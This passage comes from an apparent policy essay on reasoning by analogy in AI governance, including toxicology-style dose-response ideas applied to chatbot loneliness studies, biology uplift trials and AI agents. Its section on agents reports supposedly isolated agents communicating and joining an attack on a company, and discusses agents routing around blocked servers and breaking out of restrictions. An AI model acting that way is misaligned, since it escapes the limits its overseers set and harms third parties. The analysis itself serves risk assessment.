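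### Hesse's columns

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a better method in 1966. She put the source and the target in two columns, with corresponding features side by side, and sorted the rows using terms that partly came from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of features that both are known to have. The negative analogy consists of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, and any prediction comes from there. A comparison between medicines and general-purpose AI models might begin like this:

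| | Medicines | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The company that profits from the product also runs most of the tests | The same |
| Negative analogy | The molecule stays the same after approval | Developers and customers keep changing the model |
| Neutral analogy | Small trials help to predict the effects of wide use | Unknown |

The rows of the table show how alike the two things are, and each column shows how the features of one thing depend on each other. Hesse thought a good argument needed causal relations between the source's features. She also required some observable similarity between source and target, and she ruled out an analogy if researchers had shown that the target lacked an essential property of the source. For example, physicists learned a lot about heat by comparing it with a flowing fluid, but later found that heat can turn into work and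 so is not conserved. Because conservation is central to the theory of fluids, Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable after that discovery.

Each of her requirements excludes some good arguments. In 1769 Joseph Priestley suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of distance, because neither force acts inside a hollow sphere. The two forces are alike mainly in their mathematics. Franklin knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties on his list with the thirteenth. Whether a difference is "essential" depends on the conclusion. An AI model keeps changing, which is an essential difference if the argument is that one approval should be enough for a model because it is enough for a drug. The changes hardly matter to an argument that AI developers should announce their tests in advance, as drug makers do.

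### Bartha's conditions

Bartha built his account around this last point. He asks the person making the argument to state how, in the source, the known similarities are linked to the feature to be predicted. This link shows which features of the source are critical. There must also be some reason to think the same link could hold in the target, which means the target must not differ from the source in any critical feature.

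His simplest example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. With a perimeter of 12, a 3 by 3 square has an area of 9, while a 2 by 4 rectangle has an area of only 8. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes have three dimensions and rectangles have two, but this difference is a problem only if the proof for rectangles uses some property that boxes lack, so one has to check the proof.

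British courts have reasoned similarly. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. The company could have foreseen the harm, and she had no chance to inspect the contents before drinking. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. But when a defective crane injured a workman, a court refused to apply it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift has much more in common with a crane than with a bottle of ginger beer, but the reasons for holding the manufacturer liable applied to the lift and not to the crane.

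An advocate of testing AI in stages, as drugs are tested, can use the same method. Small drug trials are informative mainly because later patients will take the same molecule and have much the same organs. The advocate therefore has to say what stays the same between a small trial of an AI model and its release to millions of users. Listing more ways in which AI companies resemble drug companies does not help.

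### Norton's local facts

John Norton, another philosopher of science, rejects all such general conditions. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021), he argues that no formal scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, however many clauses philosophers add. In his view, a particular fact that covers both the source and the target justifies the inference. He calls this the "fact of analogy".

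Norton's main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and grow until they joined the bright part. On earth, the rising sun lights mountain tops before it reaches the plains. Galileo concluded that the bright points were mountain tops, and used the geometry of triangles to estimate that the highest stood about four miles above the surface. Norton points out that the comparison with the earth is almost unnecessary, since Galileo could equally have described a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The inference works because light travels in straight lines and produces the same kind of shadow on any uneven body. By contrast, only appearance supported the comparison between the moon's depressions and seas, and the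 depressions contain no water.

Engineers treat analogies in the way Norton recommends. When hot gas flows through a tube, friction slows it down and the walls take up some of its heat. According to the Reynolds analogy, both processes work by the same mechanism. Engineers express this as an equation between a measure of friction, *f*, and a measure of heat transfer, the Stanton number *St*:

$$St = \frac{f}{8}$$

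If *f* is 0.02, the Stanton number should be 0.0025. This is useful because friction is easy to measure from the drop in pressure, while heat transfer is not. Engineers learned how far to trust the equation by testing it, rather than by weighing similarities against differences. It is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal scheme and that Norton's account suits these two examples. But he argues that researchers often discover the shared fact only at the end of their research. Some nineteenth-century physicists suspected, without independent evidence, that atoms give off light much as a tuning fork gives off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light. The idea turned out to be wrong, but Bartha thinks it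 was reasonable to look for the ratios, which is hard to explain on Norton's account.

Bartha and Norton are partly answering different questions. Bartha's conditions help people decide which comparisons are worth testing, while Norton's advice to collect the facts is better for deciding when to rely on one. Regulators have to rely on some comparisons before anyone has collected the facts, but they can still ask what facts would be needed and whether researchers could find them.

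### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

Toxicologists have tested one such comparison directly. Carbon nanotubes are microscopic cylinders of carbon that manufacturers value for their strength and lightness. Matthijs Maas notes in *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of metaphors for AI, that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms strongly influenced early debates about nanotechnology. A more comforting comparison was with graphite, the fairly harmless material in pencils, which is also carbon and has a similar arrangement of atoms.

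Carbon nanotubes are chemically more similar to graphite than to asbestos, but asbestos doesn't cause disease mainly because of its chemical composition. Cells called macrophages clear the body of foreign particles by swallowing them. They can't fully swallow a fibre that is much longer than they are, so they keep releasing substances that inflame the surrounding tissue. If the fibre doesn't dissolve or break up, the inflammation continues, and over decades it can contribute to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. Asbestos fibres are therefore harmful mainly because they are long, thin and durable. Some nanotubes have all three features, while others are short or form tangled balls.

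This explanation predicts that long nanotubes should behave like asbestos and short ones should not. *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity* (Poland, Duffin, Kinloch and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of this. The team injected long nanotubes into some mice and short or tangled ones into others, in the abdominal cavity, which has the same kind of lining as the chest. For comparison, other mice received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres, or non-fibrous carbon particles. Within a week, the long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres had caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells around material the body can't remove. The short or tangled nanotubes and the short asbestos fibres had little effect.

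If the researchers had tested only long fibres, they would have learned that some nanotubes are as inflammatory as asbestos, but not why. Short asbestos was also fairly harmless in this test, so length distinguishes the harmful fibres better than whether they are made of asbestos or carbon. "Nanotubes are like asbestos" and "nanotubes are like graphite" were therefore both too broad. In Norton's terms, the fact of analogy concerns long, durable fibres in general, of which asbestos was the best-known example.

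The pilot study injected the fibres, which bypasses the lungs, so it doesn't show how many a worker would breathe in or how many would reach the lining of the chest. The mice developed inflammation, not cancer, but a week is too short to observe a cancer that usually takes decades to develop. Toxicologists would call the study good evidence of a hazard but weak evidence about the size of the risk. It still gave manufacturers a reason to be cautious with long nanotubes, and perhaps to make short ones where those would work.

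Asbestos also shows that the features that matter in an analogy depend on the conclusion. Zittrain compared machine learning with asbestos because companies put both into products without the buyer's knowledge. Fibre length is irrelevant to that comparison, just as builders' record-keeping was irrelevant when Poland and colleagues compared asbestos with nanotubes. Toxicologists had spent decades finding out how asbestos does its damage before anyone asked about nanotubes, so they knew what to vary in the experiment. AI researchers seldom have a feature as well understood as fibre length to test. Claims that AI will harm society "like" an earlier technology often lack such an understanding of the cause, because historians still disagree about why the earlier technology did harm or why a policy succeeded.

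### How governance scholars choose their parallels

The Institute for Law & AI survey lists 55 comparisons that people writing about AI governance can choose from. Maas sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The comparisons include a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, the new electricity and a "societal pollutant" or toxin. The toxin comparison refers to AI making online information less reliable and has little to do with toxicology's methods.

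Maas advises against looking for the correct metaphor. He suggests asking instead which metaphors a discussion relies on, what the alternatives are, what each one highlights and how well, what it hides, and what it implies for regulation. In his view a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This is fair for metaphors used to draw attention to something, but some of his own examples contain claims that are true or false. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems sophisticated "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies, and proposed comparing a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Whether a model contains copies is a factual question, and the collage argument is much weaker if it doesn't.

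Another of his examples is a good case of a critical disanalogy. Security researchers often publish the software flaws they find, which has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers. Some people have argued on these grounds that AI researchers should also publish potentially dangerous work. Publication helps defenders because they can then repair the software. But if an AI system makes it easier to deceive people, the weakness is in human judgment or social institutions, which are much harder to repair. Someone who asked Maas's question about what a comparison hides would probably notice this. However, none of his questions is about whether the source field's policy worked for the reason people suppose, which is where Bartha would start.

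The choice of cases can also be informative. Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. These technologies differ in how easily regulators can control their spread. Making a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials that inspectors can try to track, whereas anyone can copy an encryption program once it is public. Training a large AI model is closer to the nuclear case, since it takes many specialised chips, but a model that people can download is closer to encryption. It is easier to see which feature a policy depends on when the cases differ in this way than when they are all of the same kind.

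### The California report

The most prominent recent use of historical comparison in AI policy is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In September 2024, around the time he vetoed an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders to advise on how the state should govern AI. In the report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues treat case comparisons as evidence, alongside simulations and tests that deliberately try to make a system fail. They argue that policymakers should not have to wait for harm to happen, and that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

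The report draws one main lesson from each of three histories, those of the internet, tobacco and oil. Engineers designed the internet's basic rules for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student's program, written to count the machines on the network, spread out of control and infected 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses remained after the internet became commercial, which suggests that early design choices are hard to undo. Tobacco companies had their own evidence that smoking was harmful but publicly stressed doubt, so the report recommends making companies disclose what they know. Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the companies publicly played it down, so the report concludes that outsiders should check companies' assessments.

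Bommasani and colleagues state the limits of these comparisons more carefully than most. They say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and point out that many have published safety frameworks. They also note that developers can test AI systems in isolation and have more control over their release than the internet's designers had. They give three shorter examples of regulation that worked (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) and explain why these may make the comparison look stronger than it is. A state can enforce a building code within its borders, but software crosses them easily. Wearing a seat belt makes a driver safer whatever other drivers do, but people can't escape AI's effects on society by avoiding it themselves.

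The lessons drawn from tobacco and oil are less secure than the histories. In both cases, independent scientists had reached much the same conclusions as the companies. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964. Bommasani and colleagues say that the oil companies' findings matched academic projections. So secrecy can't fully explain the delay. Campaigns to spread doubt also played a part, and a rule that only required companies to publish their research might not have stopped them. Bommasani and colleagues partly accept this when they say that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. The case for disclosure may be stronger for AI, if developers hold evidence about unreleased models that no university can reproduce.

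To keep their comparisons rigorous, Bommasani and colleagues looked at moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is an explicit rule for choosing moments within a history, but not for choosing tobacco over, say, aspirin. They picked the main cases for what these show about early action and transparency, so the cases can illustrate those lessons but can't test them. Behrens and Özcan did give criteria for choosing whole industries, such as the potential for large and irreversible harm. Hatz's review of nuclear analogies also has explicit criteria, but they are for choosing which papers to include, not which events to compare. Maas was collecting metaphors, so the only selection rule needed was that people had used them.

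A stricter rule would be to choose cases by their starting conditions, before looking at how they ended. To test the lesson about disclosure, one would list industries in which companies knew more about a danger than the public did, then compare those that had to disclose with those that didn't. Tobacco could go on such a list, and so could the report's pesticide example, since regulators require toxicity studies and re-evaluate products after approval. But with only these two cases, it would be hard to separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of the many other differences between them.

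### Do structured comparisons predict better?

Some experimental evidence suggests that a more disciplined use of analogies helps forecasters. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid and a nurses' pay dispute, and asked them to choose from a list what the parties would eventually decide. Experts who used only their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

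Other experts used a fixed procedure. They wrote down similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was to the one in question, and said which of the listed outcomes each had led to. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so that the experts couldn't adjust it to fit their hunches. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

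The improvement in accuracy from 32 to 46 percent is worthwhile, although more than half the forecasts were still wrong. The 60 percent figure doesn't show that anyone could do as well by listing more analogies, because experts who can recall several relevant conflicts, and took part in one, may know more about the subject.

The method's success is also slightly surprising, because it relies on ratings of overall similarity, which Bartha considers a poor guide. It may have worked because the source and the target were both disputes between people. Union negotiators and company directors want much the same things from one dispute to the next, so the link that Bartha requires was probably present in most of the analogies the experts thought of. If so, the results are more encouraging for comparisons about how companies and governments will behave than about what AI systems will do. The results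 also depend on having a list of possible outcomes and finding out later which one occurred. Few arguments about AI governance have either, but people making them could still follow part of the procedure by writing down their cases and the outcomes before drawing a lesson.

### Testing two borrowings

Toxicologists, for example, divide a harmless dose by an uncertainty factor of 100. Someone might propose that AI developers likewise treat a model as safe only if its measured ability is at most a hundredth of the level that would cause concern. The positive analogy is reasonably strong. Toxicologists use tests on rats to judge risks to people, much as AI developers use laboratory tests to judge risks in the outside world, and both kinds of test may understate the danger.

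The critical part of the parallel is why toxicologists use a safety factor of 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. They have kept it because researchers could compare how rats and people, and different people, respond to the same chemicals. If people had routinely turned out to be 500 times more sensitive than rats, toxicologists would have had to change the factor. The evidence that supports it is about livers, kidneys and genes.

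AI has no counterpart to these data. A counterpart would have to show, for many models, how far the results of developers' tests fall short of what people later achieve with the same models. If researchers measured this for 40 models and found that in 38 of them skilled outsiders got no more than three times as much out of the model as the developer had, there would be an argument for a factor of three, at least for similar models and as long as the outsiders' methods didn't improve. That argument would not depend on the toxicologists' factor of 100. Borrowing their factor fails on Bartha's account, because AI lacks the features that support the number, and on Norton's, because no fact covers both cases. The analogy supports only the suggestion that somebody should collect such data for AI.

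The other borrowing is the Red Book's separation of risk assessment from risk management. Here the link is incentives, because assessors with a stake in the decision can pick the assumptions that suit them. The critical conditions are therefore that the assessor has some discretion and cares about the result.

Both conditions hold for AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues describe methods for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc", without common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, so a developer has much room to choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and what score counts as worrying. The developer also earns money from releasing the model and loses ground to competitors by waiting. Outsiders have had limited means of checking. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness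 about their efforts to reduce them.

The Red Book, though, was about public agencies, which might want to regulate a substance or avoid regulating it but had no product to sell. This difference doesn't count against the borrowing, because a company with a product to sell has at least as strong a reason to prefer one answer. A more serious difference is that AI developers may know far more about their models than anyone else, so an assessor with no ties to the company might do a worse job. The Red Book's more modest advice carries over best. It recommends settling the awkward choices in writing before the results come in, and stating the estimate of risk separately from the decision about release. A developer could do both with its existing staff, although outsiders would have to take this on trust unless they could see the documents.

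The history of tobacco leaves little doubt that companies can distort assessments of their own products, but it doesn't show how much formally separating assessment from the companies would have helped. For AI, researchers could find out by giving outside testers the same model, level of access and amount of time as the developer's own team. If the outsiders regularly found more dangerous abilities, there would be a strong case for having outsiders do the assessment. If the results agreed, the separation might still increase public trust, but it would be hard to argue that it made the estimates more accurate.

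## Whether AI has a counterpart to dose and exposure

Toxicologists can apply the Red Book's four steps to a chemical because they know what to look for: a harmful substance, its amount, its route into the body, the person exposed to it, and an injury that a doctor can recognise. People who propose assessing AI in the same way usually say what replaces the substance, but not always what replaces the other elements. These counterparts also depend on the harm. The table below covers a chemical and three kinds of AI harm: the effects of heavy chatbot use on the user, a model's help to someone attempting a dangerous task, and damage by AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions, such as running code, with little supervision.

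| | Chemical | Heavy chatbot use | Help with a dangerous task | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | The substance | The chatbot, including its tone and memory | The model, with or without safeguards | The model with its tools and permissions |
| Amount | Milligrams per kilogram a day | Minutes a day, or months of use | Unclear | Perhaps the number of agents and their running time |
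| Route | Food, air, skin | Conversation, or the human company it replaces | A user who acts on the answers | Any computer system the agents can reach |
| Person harmed | The person exposed | The user | Someone other than the user | Usually someone other than the user |
| Measured harm | Organ damage, tumours | Loneliness, emotional dependence | Success at a harmless substitute task | Unauthorised actions and the damage they do |

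As well as an entry in each row, a dose-response assessment needs evidence that changing the dose changes the harm. The most reliable way to get this evidence is to vary the dose deliberately.

### Heavy chatbot use

People are exposed to chatbots in an almost literal sense. Researchers can count minutes of use much as toxicologists count milligrams, and minutes have a true zero and equal units, which scores on a virology test lack. The user is also the person at risk, and psychologists have standard questionnaires for measuring loneliness. It is harder to establish whether time spent with a chatbot causes that loneliness.

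*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral, professional manner, or spoke to one with a more expressive manner. Some chose their own topics, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

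Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused these changes. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

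The results for time spent look most like a dose-response relation. People who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, and someone whose partner leaves in the second week may well become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The word "correlated" in the paper's abstract is therefore more accurate than the claim in one of its headings that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

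The adjustment for time also weakens the comparisons between conditions, because the assigned condition affected how long people used the chatbot. People given the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. If the analysts compare a typist and a speaker who each used the chatbot for five minutes, the typist is a heavier user than most of the typing group and the speaker is a lighter user than most of the expressive-voice group, so they are probably different sorts of people. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not people matched on something that the assignment changed. The difference in minutes between the groups is a properly randomised result, and it has no close parallel with an ordinary solvent, whose manufacturer can't easily redesign it to make people inhale more.

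Longer studies have not settled whether chatbot use lowers well-being or low well-being leads people to use chatbots more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up more intensive or more personal use had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found evidence in both directions. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, and people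 who felt less connected on a broader measure later turned to chatbots more.

Researchers can test the effect of exposure by controlling the amount of AI use directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked the sites. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median level of loneliness to about the 46th percentile. They also met more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being did not change detectably. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended.

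This is the best evidence so far that the amount of ordinary chatbot use affects loneliness, but it is not strong. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 percent of the fourteen-day group, who stood to earn much more by staying. A reanalysis that allowed for this difference in dropout gave similar results. The study also compared only two lengths of abstinence, which is too few to show the shape of a dose-response curve.

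Zhao and colleagues also checked whether abstinence helped heavier users more, as a simple dose-response relation would suggest. The effect was about the same whatever amount of daily use people reported, but it was larger for people who had held an account for longer. Perhaps accumulated exposure matters more than daily use, as with some chronic poisons. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in other ways.

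A more basic difficulty is that a minute of chatbot use may have no fixed effect. Two milligrams of a solvent affect the liver in the same way whatever the person would otherwise have swallowed, but an hour with a chatbot may replace either dinner with friends or television. Most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used AI mainly to get things done, not for company. After giving it up, some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through work problems with colleagues. If AI makes people lonelier by removing occasions to ask each other for things, the harm depends on what the chatbot displaces as well as on what it says. This may help explain why trials disagree. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, which are no substitute for company either.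 The trial found no overall effect on loneliness.

The chatbot's behaviour can vary in strength too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) explicitly borrowed the dose-response curve from pharmacology and toxicology. They made five versions of the same model using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The coldest version, at a steering strength of −1, was formal and avoided personal talk, while the warmest, at +1, joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

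The curve peaked at the moderately warm version, at +0.5, which people found the most engaging and became most attached to. The warmest version put some of them off. Toxicologists test high doses because they expect harm to increase with the dose, but testing only the warmest chatbot would have underestimated how attached people can become. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, not far from the peak.

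They found no discernible effect of warmth on emotional or social health, and the results rule out effects larger than about 0.1 standard deviations. So the curve describes attachment, which may or may not be harmful. The warmth scale also lacks a true zero, because 0 means only that the researchers left the original model's manner unchanged. A setting of +0.005 therefore doesn't produce a hundredth of the warmth of +0.5.

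An average can also hide people who are unusually sensitive. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, and estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions, though low well-being may be part of why they sought it. The chatbot's manner may also matter over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people were less satisfied with their real social lives after three weeks with a chatbot that tended to agree with them.

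For chatbots, researchers can already carry out hazard identification, and exposure assessment mostly requires getting usage records. Dose-response assessment makes sense but lacks data. None of these trials assigned people to different amounts of daily use, such as 0, 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and until one does, a recommended daily limit would be a guess.

### Help with a dangerous task

When a model helps someone make a weapon, the person exposed to the model is not the person harmed. The user gains an ability and then has to act on it. Assessors therefore measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing it as a ratio:

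$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

A *U* of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a *U* of 5 means people do five times as well with it. People in the comparison group should still have search engines and textbooks, since anyone attempting the task in real life would. When performance means the share of people who succeed, *U* is calculated the same way as the relative risk that epidemiologists use to compare exposed and unexposed groups.

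*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that supplies both numbers. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

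The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2 percent), and so did five without (6.6 percent), which gives

$$U = \frac{5.2}{6.6} \approx 0.8$$

Taken literally, the result means that the models made people slightly less likely to succeed, but two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but with so few successes the trial had only a modest chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

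Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is compatible with the 0.8, which is for completing a whole sequence rather than a single task. The estimate of 1.4 uses more evidence, including a cell culture task that 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the others completed. But the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect a *U* of 5 or more, and both results make a *U* that high unlikely for these models and these novices.

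The ratio measures only the response. Anyone plotting a dose-response curve still has to choose a measure of dose, and each candidate has problems.

One candidate for dose is how much a person uses the model. Within the AI group, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation. The evidence is weak, because people chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck may have asked more questions. The interval is also wide enough to include a considerable benefit from heavier use. Still, reading twice as many answers probably doesn't reliably help twice as much, because a person may need only one correct answer, and additional wrong answers don't help.

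Another candidate is the model's capability, which is what policymakers usually want to know about. But the trial compared models from one period with no AI, so it gives only one point on a curve of effect against capability, plus the trivial point that no AI gives no uplift. Many curves fit both points. The effect might grow steadily with each generation, or it might stay near 1 until a model can correct a novice's mistakes and then jump. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give comparable novices the same tasks with models from several generations.

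Vaccaro and colleagues' review of published studies includes something closer to a series. On a test about reconstructing a virus, Anthropic's figures were 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The review found no published sample sizes for these figures, so nobody outside the company can judge how much of the rise is chance. On another task, drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, the figure for Sonnet 3.7 was 2.1 in a study from its release and 1.5 in a later one. If two studies of a similar task can differ this much, three points are too few to establish a trend.

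Uplift also depends heavily on the kind of task. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. Whether such tests predict what people can do in a laboratory is a separate question, but the gap between 4.2 and 1.4 means that no single uplift figure for a model applies to every task.

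Even with more points, the curve would differ from a toxicologist's because a later model is closer to a new compound than to a larger dose of an earlier model, and it may be more potent or act in a different way. Toxicologists also extrapolate downwards, from doses that harm rats to the smaller doses that people receive, and they know that the added risk at zero dose is zero. AI assessors mostly need to extrapolate upwards, from models they have tested to more capable ones, and they have no similar fixed point to limit their error.

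Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression to earlier trials and using it to forecast *U* for new models from their benchmark scores. This could save months of work each time a developer releases an update. But their review contains only nine numerical values of *U*, spread over four kinds of task. A regression with several benchmarks and three or four data points per task will fit those points almost perfectly but will be poor at predicting *U* for new models.

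The ratio is also unreliable when the task is very hard. If nobody succeeds without AI, the denominator is zero and *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have, but in a small trial it could easily be a false alarm. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6 percent, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a comparison group of 20 people has about a one in four chance of producing no successes. A single success in the AI group would then make *U* infinite.

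Even a perfect measurement of *U* would not be an estimate of risk. If 200 people a year try to make a certain weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, there will be one success every 50 years on average. A *U* of 1.4 would shorten this to about 36 years, and a *U* of 4.2 to about 12. With 2,000 people trying, each interval would be ten times shorter. AI might also persuade more people to try, and *U* would not measure this, because researchers assign the task to everyone in the trial.

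The counterpart of exposure is the number of people who try to use AI for a dangerous task. This number is meaningful, but data on it are poor because such people are rare and hide what they are doing. Developers can search their records for suspicious requests, but they can't see requests made to a downloaded model on a private computer. Hazard identification is possible for dangerous tasks, and researchers have started to measure the size of the effect, but a dose-response curve has no agreed meaning until someone chooses and justifies a measure of dose. For now, an assessor can report how much a particular model helps particular people with a particular task. This is useful for deciding on safeguards, but it can't be used to set a safe level of capability the way a harmless dose is used to set a reference dose.

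### Agents that act

A chemical does not seek out routes of exposure or adapt to measures that block them. Solvent vapour drifts with the air, and if a workshop owner installs a fan, the concentration falls by an amount an engineer can calculate.

AI agents sometimes do something similar. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

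A more capable AI agent is both more likely to reach a system and more dangerous once it does. This is a critical difference from toxicology, where exposure assessment usually treats the route of exposure as independent of the hazard. An assessor who combines an estimate of access based on last year's agents with the abilities of this year's will tend to underestimate the risk.

Agents' ability to find other routes also affects the value of safeguards. If 80 percent of people's exposure to a chemical came through one pipe, closing the pipe would remove that 80 percent. Suppose that in testing, 80 percent of agents' unauthorised actions go through one badly protected server. If half of the blocked agents find another way, closing the server removes only 40 percent of the unauthorised actions. The assessor can't learn how many will find another way from records of the routes agents used before,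 so somebody has to close the server and run the test again.

Human behaviour complicates ordinary exposure assessment too. People open windows, ignore labels and take more tablets than they should. But the substance has no part in these decisions, and habits usually change slowly enough for surveys to track. Terrorism is a closer parallel to AI, since attackers choose targets based partly on how well each is defended.

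The amount is no easier to define. An assessor could count agents, or the hours they run, and assume that incidents rise in proportion. That is reasonable if the events are independent. If 3,000 separate runs produce no unauthorised action, then by the rule of thumb used for rats without tumours, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 runs. But the method fails when agents can share what they find, because one agent's discovery becomes available to all the others. This means that 700 agents in the same attack are not 700 independent observations, and 3,000 runs without an incident may be a poor guide to the next 3,000 if an agent in one of those finds a way to communicate with the others.

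Some steps of a toxicological assessment still apply to AI agents. Testers can identify the hazard by giving agents opportunities to exceed their instructions and seeing whether they take them. A developer can do a modest form of exposure assessment by listing the systems, passwords and payment accounts within an agent's reach, and can remove those it doesn't need. The developer can also estimate how often agents break out of a particular set of restrictions, provided that it reports the restrictions along with the rate. But a dose-response curve can't give a safe number of agents, because a limit of 100 would protect nobody if one of them found an open connection, and even a million might do no harm if they had no access to anything valuable.

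## Whether test results carry over to systems in use

Toxicologists mostly judge a chemical's danger to people from tests on rats or on human cells in a dish, or from data on similar chemicals. AI developers judge how a model will behave with millions of users from its answers to a few hundred or a few thousand test questions. In both cases the results are useful only if they carry over to the people and situations that matter, and toxicologists have had decades to check how often theirs do.

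### Rats, cells and people

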